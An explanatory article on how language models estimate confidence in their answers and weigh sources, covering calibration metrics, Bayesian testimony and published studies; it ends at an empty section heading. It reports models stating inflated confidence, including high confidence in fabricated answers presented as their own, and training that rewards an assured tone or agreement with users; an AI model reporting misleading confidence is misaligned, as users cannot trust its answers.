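# How an AI System Can Judge What It Knows and Which Sources to Trust

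## What it means for a system to be right about how sure it is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people now ask them about almost anything, from drug doses to case law. Some of the answers are wrong. Researchers call a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. It usually reads as smoothly as a true statement, and users often have no quick way to check it. They would be better off if the system could judge how much to trust each of its answers, and which documents to believe when documents conflict.

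### Where a model's beliefs come from

During pretraining, one stage of making a model, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of that text. Nobody enters facts one by one, but the model will complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" more accurately if its parameters encode the answer. Over billions of sentences, the parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls this store parametric knowledge. Pretraining rewards matching the text and includes no separate test for truth, so it rewards learning an error that many people repeat in print as much as learning a fact repeated equally often.

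Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. People or other programs grade its answers, and further training makes the highly graded ones more likely. Graders may reward a confident tone or agreement with the user as well as correctness, so this stage affects both what a model asserts and how sure it sounds.

Many assistants also search the web or a set of files when they receive a question, and the retrieved pages become part of the model's input. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) treats models with and without such tools separately. A model without them has only its parameters, while one that can look things up also needs some way of weighing a retrieved page against its parameters when the two disagree. Researchers call this disagreement a knowledge conflict, and use the same term when two retrieved pages contradict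 each other.

Philosophers dispute whether any of this amounts to belief. Marchal and colleagues set the question aside to study what AI systems do, though they cite scholars who deny that these systems hold justified beliefs as people do. We can leave the dispute open and still define a model's belief as whatever it asserts and acts on consistently across contexts.

A system with beliefs of this kind has to judge both its own answers and the claims other people make, whether in a retrieved page, a user's message or its training text. These tasks overlap because nearly everything in the system's parameters began as somebody's claim. People also rely on claims made by others. Marchal and colleagues point out that no individual can master every subject, and everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. But a person who doubts a report of rain can look out of the window, while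 a language model seldom has an equivalent way to check.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or through its internal numbers, that a particular answer is correct. The internal numbers are the most direct signal. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of $T$ tokens (the words and word-fragments that a model handles), the model computes

$$P(y \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T,$$

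with $p_t$ standing for the probability that the model gives to token number $t$, once it has the question and all the earlier tokens. Four tokens at 0.9 each give $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Long answers come out with tiny products whatever their merit, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which in this example brings back 0.9.

Users normally see only a model's text, not these figures. In that text, the model may state a confidence outright ("I am 80% sure") or convey doubt by hedging or declining to answer (abstention). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's internal probabilities can be trustworthy when its stated percentages are not, or the other way round. Anyone reporting a result therefore has to say which signal it concerns.

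*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also distinguishes confidence in one answer from uncertainty over all the possible answers. Suppose a model gives 1871 as somebody's year of birth, with 40% confidence. The remaining 60% might all be on 1872, or it might be spread over thirty different years. The model's confidence in 1871 is the same in both cases, but a user checking the date would have one alternative to consider in the first case and thirty in the second.

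The usual test of confidence figures is frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the system's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. No finite test can check this equation exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers will share the same one. Researchers instead sort the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

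$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is the bin's average confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident system fall below it.

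Accuracy does not guarantee calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same images. The newer network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

ECE has weaknesses of its own. The figure shifts with the choice of bins, and a system can bring it to zero simply by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. An older measure does better on the second count. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they thought. The proposal in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, survives as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome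 $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 if not:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better, and an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. Suppose the true chance of an event is $p$ and a forecaster states $q$. The expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

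### Three models with the same accuracy

Calibration doesn't measure how well a model separates the questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose model A answers 100 questions with 70% confidence each time and gets 70 right. Model B answers 60 of the same questions with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, then answers the other 40 with 40% confidence and gets 16 right. Both models get 70 right and have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

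Their Brier scores differ. Each of A's right answers costs $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and each wrong one $0.7^2 = 0.49$, for an average of 0.21. B's average is

$$\frac{54(0.1)^2 + 6(0.9)^2 + 16(0.6)^2 + 24(0.4)^2}{100} = 0.15.$$

Finding A's 30 errors requires checking all 100 answers, because nothing distinguishes one answer from another. With B, checking the 40 doubtful answers finds 24 of the 30 errors. This sorting accounts for the whole 0.06 gap between the scores, which equals $0.6(0.9-0.7)^2 + 0.4(0.4-0.7)^2$, the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 70%.

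The name for what B has and A lacks is discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ has a higher confidence score $\hat{s}$ than a randomly chosen wrong one $x^-$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr),$$

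with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Every comparison within Model A is a tie, which gives 0.5. Model B's answers form 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 of them, 708 are ties, and the result is 0.79.

Now add Model C, which gives the same answers as B but states 99% where B states 90%, and 80% where B states 40%.

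| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C | 99% on 60, 80% on 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

C ranks its answers exactly as B does, so its AUROC is identical, but its confidence values are badly inflated, and a user who trusted them would make worse decisions. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that goes back to research on character recognition in the 1950s. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and sending an answer for checking carries a penalty of $\gamma$, the user should accept an answer only when one minus its confidence is at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.25, B's user accepts 60 answers, 6 of them wrong, and incurs a penalty of 10 for checking the rest, for a total of 16. A's user checks everything, for a total of 25. C's user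 sees no stated risk above 20%, so accepts everything and gets 30 wrong answers, for a total of 30. Estienne and colleagues therefore object to measures based on ranking alone.

Model C is easy to correct, though. Anyone with a record of its past answers could relabel 99% as 90% and 80% as 40%, which would turn it into Model B. Guo and colleagues tried several such corrections. On most of their data, a method called temperature scaling, which fits a single number using examples held back from training, worked surprisingly well. These corrections need examples with known answers, and they assume that future questions will resemble those examples. Relabelling can't turn Model A into Model B, because A gives every answer the same figure, which doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

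Discrimination is therefore harder to obtain, and current models have a moderate amount of it. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%. A model's AUROC can also depend on when it is asked for its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 on mathematics when asked before solving the problems and 0.79 when asked afterwards.

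Brier concluded from weather forecasts that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier's formula counted rain and no-rain separately, so its scale runs to 2. On the modern scale, the scores are 0.21, the same as Model A's, and about 0.10.) He also concluded that the most useful forecasts are generally those near zero or one.

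Some papers use "calibration" to mean the ranking property, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) does throughout, so "well calibrated" may refer to a model's AUROC. Developers rarely publish figures for either kind of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration.

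### Ignorance and chance

A confidence of 50% can describe very different situations. A model might give 50% to heads on tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, and no further information would improve that estimate. It might also give 50% to the claim that a minor painter was born before 1850, which a parish register would settle. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count ambiguity in the question as aleatoric. For example, if somebody asks when "the treaty" was signed without saying which treaty, knowing more history won't resolve the ambiguity.

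The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses, though ECE and the Brier score don't distinguish them. Searching for documents, or training on more of them, can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not uncertainty about a fair coin flip. When a question is ambiguous, the model does better to ask what the user meant. Even a perfect forecaster of fair coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.25, the $p(1-p)$ of the earlier formula, so a score of 0.20 on questions that involve more chance may reflect more skill than 0.10 on questions that involve less. How much of the uncertainty counts as chance also depends on the information available. Tomorrow's rain is close to pure chance for a model with only a table of monthly averages, but much less so for one with this evening's satellite pictures.

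### Taking another's word

For other people's claims, the basic tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Suppose a system holds a claim at 30%, and a source then affirms it. On yes-or-no questions of this sort the source is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Writing $p$ for the starting probability and $r$ for the source's reliability,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{affirmed}) = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-r)(1-p)} = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.14} \approx 0.63.$$

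Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such claims, 30 are true, and the source affirms 24 of them. It also wrongly affirms 14 of the 70 false ones, so 24 of its 38 affirmations are correct. If the source had denied the claim, the probability would have dropped to about 10%. An answer from a source that is right half the time would leave the probability unchanged. A source that is right only 20% of the time is quite informative, provided the system knows this and treats its affirmations as denials and its denials as affirmations.

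The condition "whichever answer is true" matters because a source that says yes to everything will still be right 80% of the time if yes is the right answer to 80% of the questions. Its yes is no evidence for any particular claim, much as Model A's 70% was no help in finding errors. A second 80% source that affirmed the claim would raise the claim's probability from 63% to about 87%, but only if it had reached its view independently of the first.

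How likely a claim seemed beforehand matters as much as how reliable its source is. A claim held at 1% rises only to about 4% when the same 80% source asserts it. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that the more unusual a reported fact is, the less the report can do to establish it. His example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost because he had never experienced anything like it. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, though the accounts were true.

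Bayes' rule does not specify where the 80% comes from, a question philosophers have long debated under the heading of testimony. Hume held that trust in witnesses rests only on having observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", so a hearer needs independent grounds for thinking a speaker reliable. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that nature disposes people to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that a hearer may trust by default until some reason for doubt appears. Modern philosophers call these positions reductionism and non-reductionism, although the neat pairing is partly their own work. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, describes it as the way participants in the current debate portray its origins.

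The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects the main objections to each side. Reid's default seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger about whom the reader knows nothing. Hume's requirement threatens a regress, because checking what Alice says may mean relying on Bill, and checking Bill may mean relying on Carly. It also seems to leave small children with no right to believe their parents, whose record they cannot assess. One compromise, which the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has defended, requires adults to have positive reasons for trust but lets young children trust without them. A language model's history is somewhat similar. The model learns from its pretraining text before it can check any of it, and most of the later grounds for doubting one passage come from other passages, so much of the checking is circular.

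## Asking models how sure they are

People can ask a model how far to trust its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried several ways of asking in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and many later experiments build on theirs. Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and, except in one side experiment, had only been pretrained.

### Grading an answer and predicting one

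The first experiments used multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options with letters and read off the probability the model gave each letter. The letters matter because a model that writes out its answer splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In the lettered format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and even on logic questions that language models often get wrong. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

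Replacing the last option with "none of the above" undid much of this. Accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model can pick the best of several options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge whether each option is correct on its own, which is closer to what a user needs.

Kadavath and colleagues had a model grade its own answers one at a time. The model first answers a question in its own words, then sees the question and answer together and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is called P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it graded one of them also helped, though more for short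 answers than for computer code or worked mathematics. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right considerably more often than the model's answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models. But models of every size found smaller models' answers easier to grade than their own. A model's own mistakes are harder for it to detect because they are mostly answers it rates as plausible.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is predicted from the question alone, while P(True) also requires an answer to grade. To create the training data, the researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained an extra output on the model to predict the label. The table shows results for the largest model, first with P(IK) trained only on trivia,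 then with it trained on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and programming.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
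| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

P(IK) did well on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones its calibration worsened more than its discrimination. The predictor trained on trivia separated easy from hard arithmetic problems very well, but it gave them the wrong probabilities, so its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. When the task was predicting the last word of a passage, it gave almost everything a low probability. Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

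A predictor like this might only have learned which questions are hard for everybody. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions only it got right and 41% on questions only the other got right. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. P(IK) therefore carries some information about the particular model, but not much. It also responded to evidence in the prompt. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

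### What post-training does to calibration

The models people use have also gone through post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two calibration plots for the same MMLU questions, one from before post-training and one from after. In the first, the model's probabilities for options A to D generally match how often each was right. The caption to the second says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". OpenAI also found that the two versions were about equally accurate, on average, on the multiple-choice exams it tried.

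GPT-4's confidence was nevertheless a better guide to its accuracy than GPT-3.5's in at least one field. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why pretraining produces calibration that nobody asked for. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and answer A is right 60% of the time. A model that gives A the probability $q$ has an average penalty of

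$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q).$$

This is 0.696 if $q$ is 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 if $q$ is 0.6. The logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. An overconfident model could reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that long training is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. Their argument holds only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

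Post-training often uses rewards instead. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the same model's average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. The model does best by always giving answer A, and training pushes its probability for A towards certainty although A is right only 60% of the time. Human graders who prefer an assured tone may add to the effect, but it doesn't depend on them.

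The results of over 650 experiments, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, largely agreed with this account. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the same meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained ones were not, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison was between three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further to imitate example conversations, which uses the same logarithmic penalty. A third version, which was also trained to favour the higher-rated of two answers, was much worse calibrated. Learning to behave like an assistant therefore did little harm to calibration by itself. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues found no improvement in calibration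 with size in pretrained models, but the two groups measured confidence differently.

Some of the miscalibration from post-training is easy to correct. In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that a post-trained model looked badly miscalibrated on three tests, but that flattening its probabilities by the same factor on all three largely fixed the problem. The model resembled Model C from the previous section, whose confidence was too high but still ranked its answers usefully. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no such adjustment could undo.

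Training has become more intensive since then, and recent work suggests that the problem persists. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that standard post-training still degrades calibration. Many developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that this training can cause severe overconfidence. They also report that adding a reward for calibration helps but leaves models overconfident on unfamiliar data.

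A controlled comparison found less uniform results. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems in three ways. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, one wrote its own solutions while the stronger model corrected it token by token, and one learned from rewards for right answers. They measured confidence from token probabilities before and after the model worked through each problem. Before any working, the original model's confidence predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.594. The copy trained on rewards scored 0.320, which is worse than chance (0.5) and means that its confidence tended to be higher on problems it would fail. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on all four tests, including the largest, which has 500 problems.

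When confidence was measured after the model had worked through a problem, the ranking of the copies was reversed. Li and colleagues had each copy solve every problem many times and took a majority vote, first among all the solutions and then among the most confident tenth. Using only the most confident tenth raised the reward-trained copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy by about five points for the other two copies. Training on rewards had ruined the model's confidence before the working but made it more useful afterwards, so a claim that post-training spoils calibration needs to specify the kind of training and when confidence was measured.

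### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Most users can't see a model's token probabilities and can only ask it for a figure. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to their planned analyses in advance, and they list where they departed from the plan. Five of the models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six, which they call chat models, are GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On most questions, the prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and an honest probability that the answer was right.

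The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. The size of the gap depends on how much weight each question set gets. Weighting all six equally, the published figures give about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. The models were overconfident on some sets and underconfident on others, as these averages over the eleven models show.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
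|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

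The logic puzzles show that "hard" depends on the model. Four models solved at least 95% of them. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, yet claimed average confidence of between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o, for example, was right 36% of the time and claimed 86%. GPT-o3 had the opposite problem on the same puzzles, with 97% right and a claimed 82%. (Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers dropped those that some model had failed to answer in a usable form, so small differences mean little.)

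HaluEval measures something slightly different because the model rates an answer it didn't produce, which the prompt presents as the model's own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, though nearly half were fabrications. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, averaged 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when a user supplies the same words, which may explain some of the overconfidence.

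### Guessing when people will die

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to do that. In a typical question, the model has to guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and state how sure it is that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

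No real person stands behind the question. The researchers compute the chance that a guess is right from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, about a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the chance is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr).$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the chance that a person now aged $a$ gets as far as $i$. Take a woman of 90 and suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of dying is 15% at 90, 16% at 91 and 18% at 92. A guess of 91 with a margin of one year covers all three ages, so its chance of being right is

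$$0.15 + (0.85 \times 0.16) + (0.85 \times 0.84 \times 0.18) \approx 0.41.$$

A calibrated model that made this guess would state 41% confidence. LifeEval gives the correct confidence for every answer, whereas ordinary tests show only whether an answer was right.

The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Reasoning models came close at 54.2%, as did chat models at 52.8%, but the chat models were overconfident. Their stated confidence averaged 66.5%, compared with 53.5% for reasoning models, and their mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.150, compared with 0.037. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.48 for chat models and 0.94 for reasoning models.

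The models' combined stated confidence rose too little as the margin widened. With a margin of one year, it was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty, which they defined as one minus the chance that the best possible guess is right. Since the models guess almost as well as possible, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996: its stated confidence averaged about 80% and was practically unrelated to difficulty.

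The life tables are public, and some models had evidently memorised them. The researchers had another model check the answers for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3, but almost none for the two Claude Sonnet models or GPT-4o. On answers with no sign of memorised tables, the ECE was 0.037 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.084 for GPT-4o, so memorisation can't fully explain the reasoning models' lead. Training to reason may not explain it either, since the chat group includes older and smaller models. The lead also shrinks on other datasets. On SciQ, the mean ECE was 0.064 for reasoning models and 0.067 for chat models, and on BoolQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was 99% while 85% of its answers were right.

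### Is the hard-easy effect just noise?

The effect looks like a character flaw, but it can arise in a system that reasons perfectly well from imperfect information. Suppose that questions vary in the chance $a$ that the system will answer them correctly, with an average of $\mu$, and that the system has only a noisy impression $x$ of that chance. Its best estimate lies between the impression and the average:

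$$c = \mu + b\,(x - \mu), \qquad b = \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

The factor $b$ is less than 1 whenever there is noise. Averaged over many questions with the same true chance $a$, the overconfidence is

$$\bar{c} - a = (1-b)(\mu - a),$$

which is positive for questions harder than average and negative for easier ones. With $\mu$ at 0.7 and $b$ at 0.5, questions that the system gets right 30% of the time receive an average confidence of 50%, and questions it gets right 90% of the time receive 80%. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of estimates from noisy evidence to lie closer to the average than the truth does. The system in this example can be perfectly calibrated, in that half of the answers to which it gives 50% are right. The errors appear only when a researcher sorts the questions by their true difficulty, which the system could not observe.

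Michael and colleagues favour this explanation because it is the simplest, and much of their data fits it. In LifeEval, average confidence rose by about 46 points from the hardest margin to the easiest, while the true probability rose by 82, giving a $b$ of roughly 0.56. The effect was also weaker in the reasoning models, as we would expect if working through a problem gives a clearer impression of its difficulty.

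Other results fit this explanation less well. Under the formula, a system should not be overconfident on average over the questions it is used to, yet chat models were 14 points overconfident on LifeEval as a whole, and Claude Haiku 3 was 27 points overconfident. The explanation could still hold if LifeEval is harder than most of what models are asked, because they would then start from too high an average. On a straight line through the two LifeEval results, confidence equals accuracy at about 66%, well above the 53% accuracy the models achieved, which is consistent with this possibility.

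Each LifeEval question includes the margin, so a model doesn't need a noisy estimate to tell that one year is a narrower target than twenty. When a chat model gives similar confidence for both, it seems more likely that it never worked out the probability than that it misjudged how hard the question was. Chat models also seem to choose their figures by rough habit, since 91% of them were multiples of five, against 61% for reasoning models.

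The other sets don't lie on a single line either. The models were about equally accurate on SciQ and SAT-EN, but their stated confidence was 91% on one and 82% on the other. It was higher still on true-or-false trivia, although they got more of those questions wrong. Regression to the mean probably explains why confidence changes too little with difficulty, but it doesn't explain why confidence is too high overall or why it varies with the type of question. Michael and colleagues also think regression isn't the full explanation, because a system can lack relevant knowledge without having any sign that it does.

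### Newer models

The few results available for more recent models are not encouraging. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models score texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness, and state how likely each score was to fall within a set distance of the human rating. The average calibration error was 0.34 for GPT-5-nano, 0.40 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.52 for Qwen3.5-Flash. These errors are very large, though not directly comparable with those Michael and colleagues found, because rating politeness is partly a matter of taste and the models may have had little information about how strictly the raters judged. Most of the four are also small, inexpensive versions. But GPT-5-mini had the second-largest calibration error even though its ranking of the texts agreed best with the human raters',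 so being better at judging the texts did not make it better at estimating its own accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also showed that such errors can distort research results. They used GPT-5-nano to classify sentences from the minutes of the US central bank by whether they favoured tighter or looser policy, then estimated how strongly the bank's stance followed inflation. Human labels gave a coefficient of 0.086, and the model's labels gave 0.048. Keeping only the sentences for which the model reported more than 90% confidence, a step meant to remove errors, reduced the estimate further, to 0.026.

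They then tried to correct the confidence figures using examples with known answers. Some methods reduced the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but largely by moving every figure close to the model's overall accuracy. Like Model A's 70% for every answer, the corrected figures are little help in finding the mistakes.

### Confidence in the answer or in the question

A confidence figure may also depend less on the answer than it appears to. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) examined how confidence responds to language, comparing ten ways of measuring it, including P(True), P(IK) and stated confidence, on eleven models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. Rewording the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", usually made little difference as long as the answer stayed the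 same. It also made little difference if the model phrased the same answer differently. Both results are reassuring, though the rewordings were mild and all the questions were short factual ones in English.

Confidence should differ between contradictory answers, since they can't both be right. Xia and colleagues tested this by sampling ten answers to each question and comparing the confidence attached to the most common answer with that attached to the rarest. On science questions, stated confidence differed by only about 3 percentage points more between different answers than between rephrasings of the same answer. The figure was about 18 points for P(True) and necessarily zero for P(IK), which depends only on the question.

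Standard measures can miss this failure completely. Suppose a method ignores the answer and always reports the exact chance that the model will get the question right, and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Its ECE is practically zero. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, it also had an AUROC of 0.83, within the range that current models achieve on factual questions. Yet it would give the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

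Whether that is a fault depends on what the stated confidence is used for. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration to a single response from calibration to capability, where capability is the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly if asked afresh. The two differ because models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. If $\mu_i$ is the model's chance of success on question $i$ and $s_i$ is its stated confidence, the expected squared error against a single response is $(s_i-\mu_i)^2 + \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, the same sum as for the forecaster in the previous section. The first term is the error about capability. The second comes from the randomness of the answers, and no confidence based on the question alone can remove it. A model that solves a problem in six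 attempts out of ten and reports 60% is exactly right about its capability, but its expected Brier score is still 0.24 when researchers grade one attempt.

A developer deciding how many attempts to pay for needs to know the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts will succeed, which is $1-(1-\mu_i)^k$. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting this chance on 500 mathematics problems with Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. One used perfect knowledge of whether a particular response was right, and the other used an imperfect estimate of capability that a small classifier had learned to make from the model's internal numbers. For 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.154 with perfect knowledge of the one response and 0.013 with the capability estimate. A user with a single answer needs to know whether that answer is right, and P(True) suits that purpose better than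 P(IK). *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to report one figure before reasoning, which should match its success rate over several attempts, and another afterwards, which should reflect whether the answer it has given is right.

### A feeling of knowing

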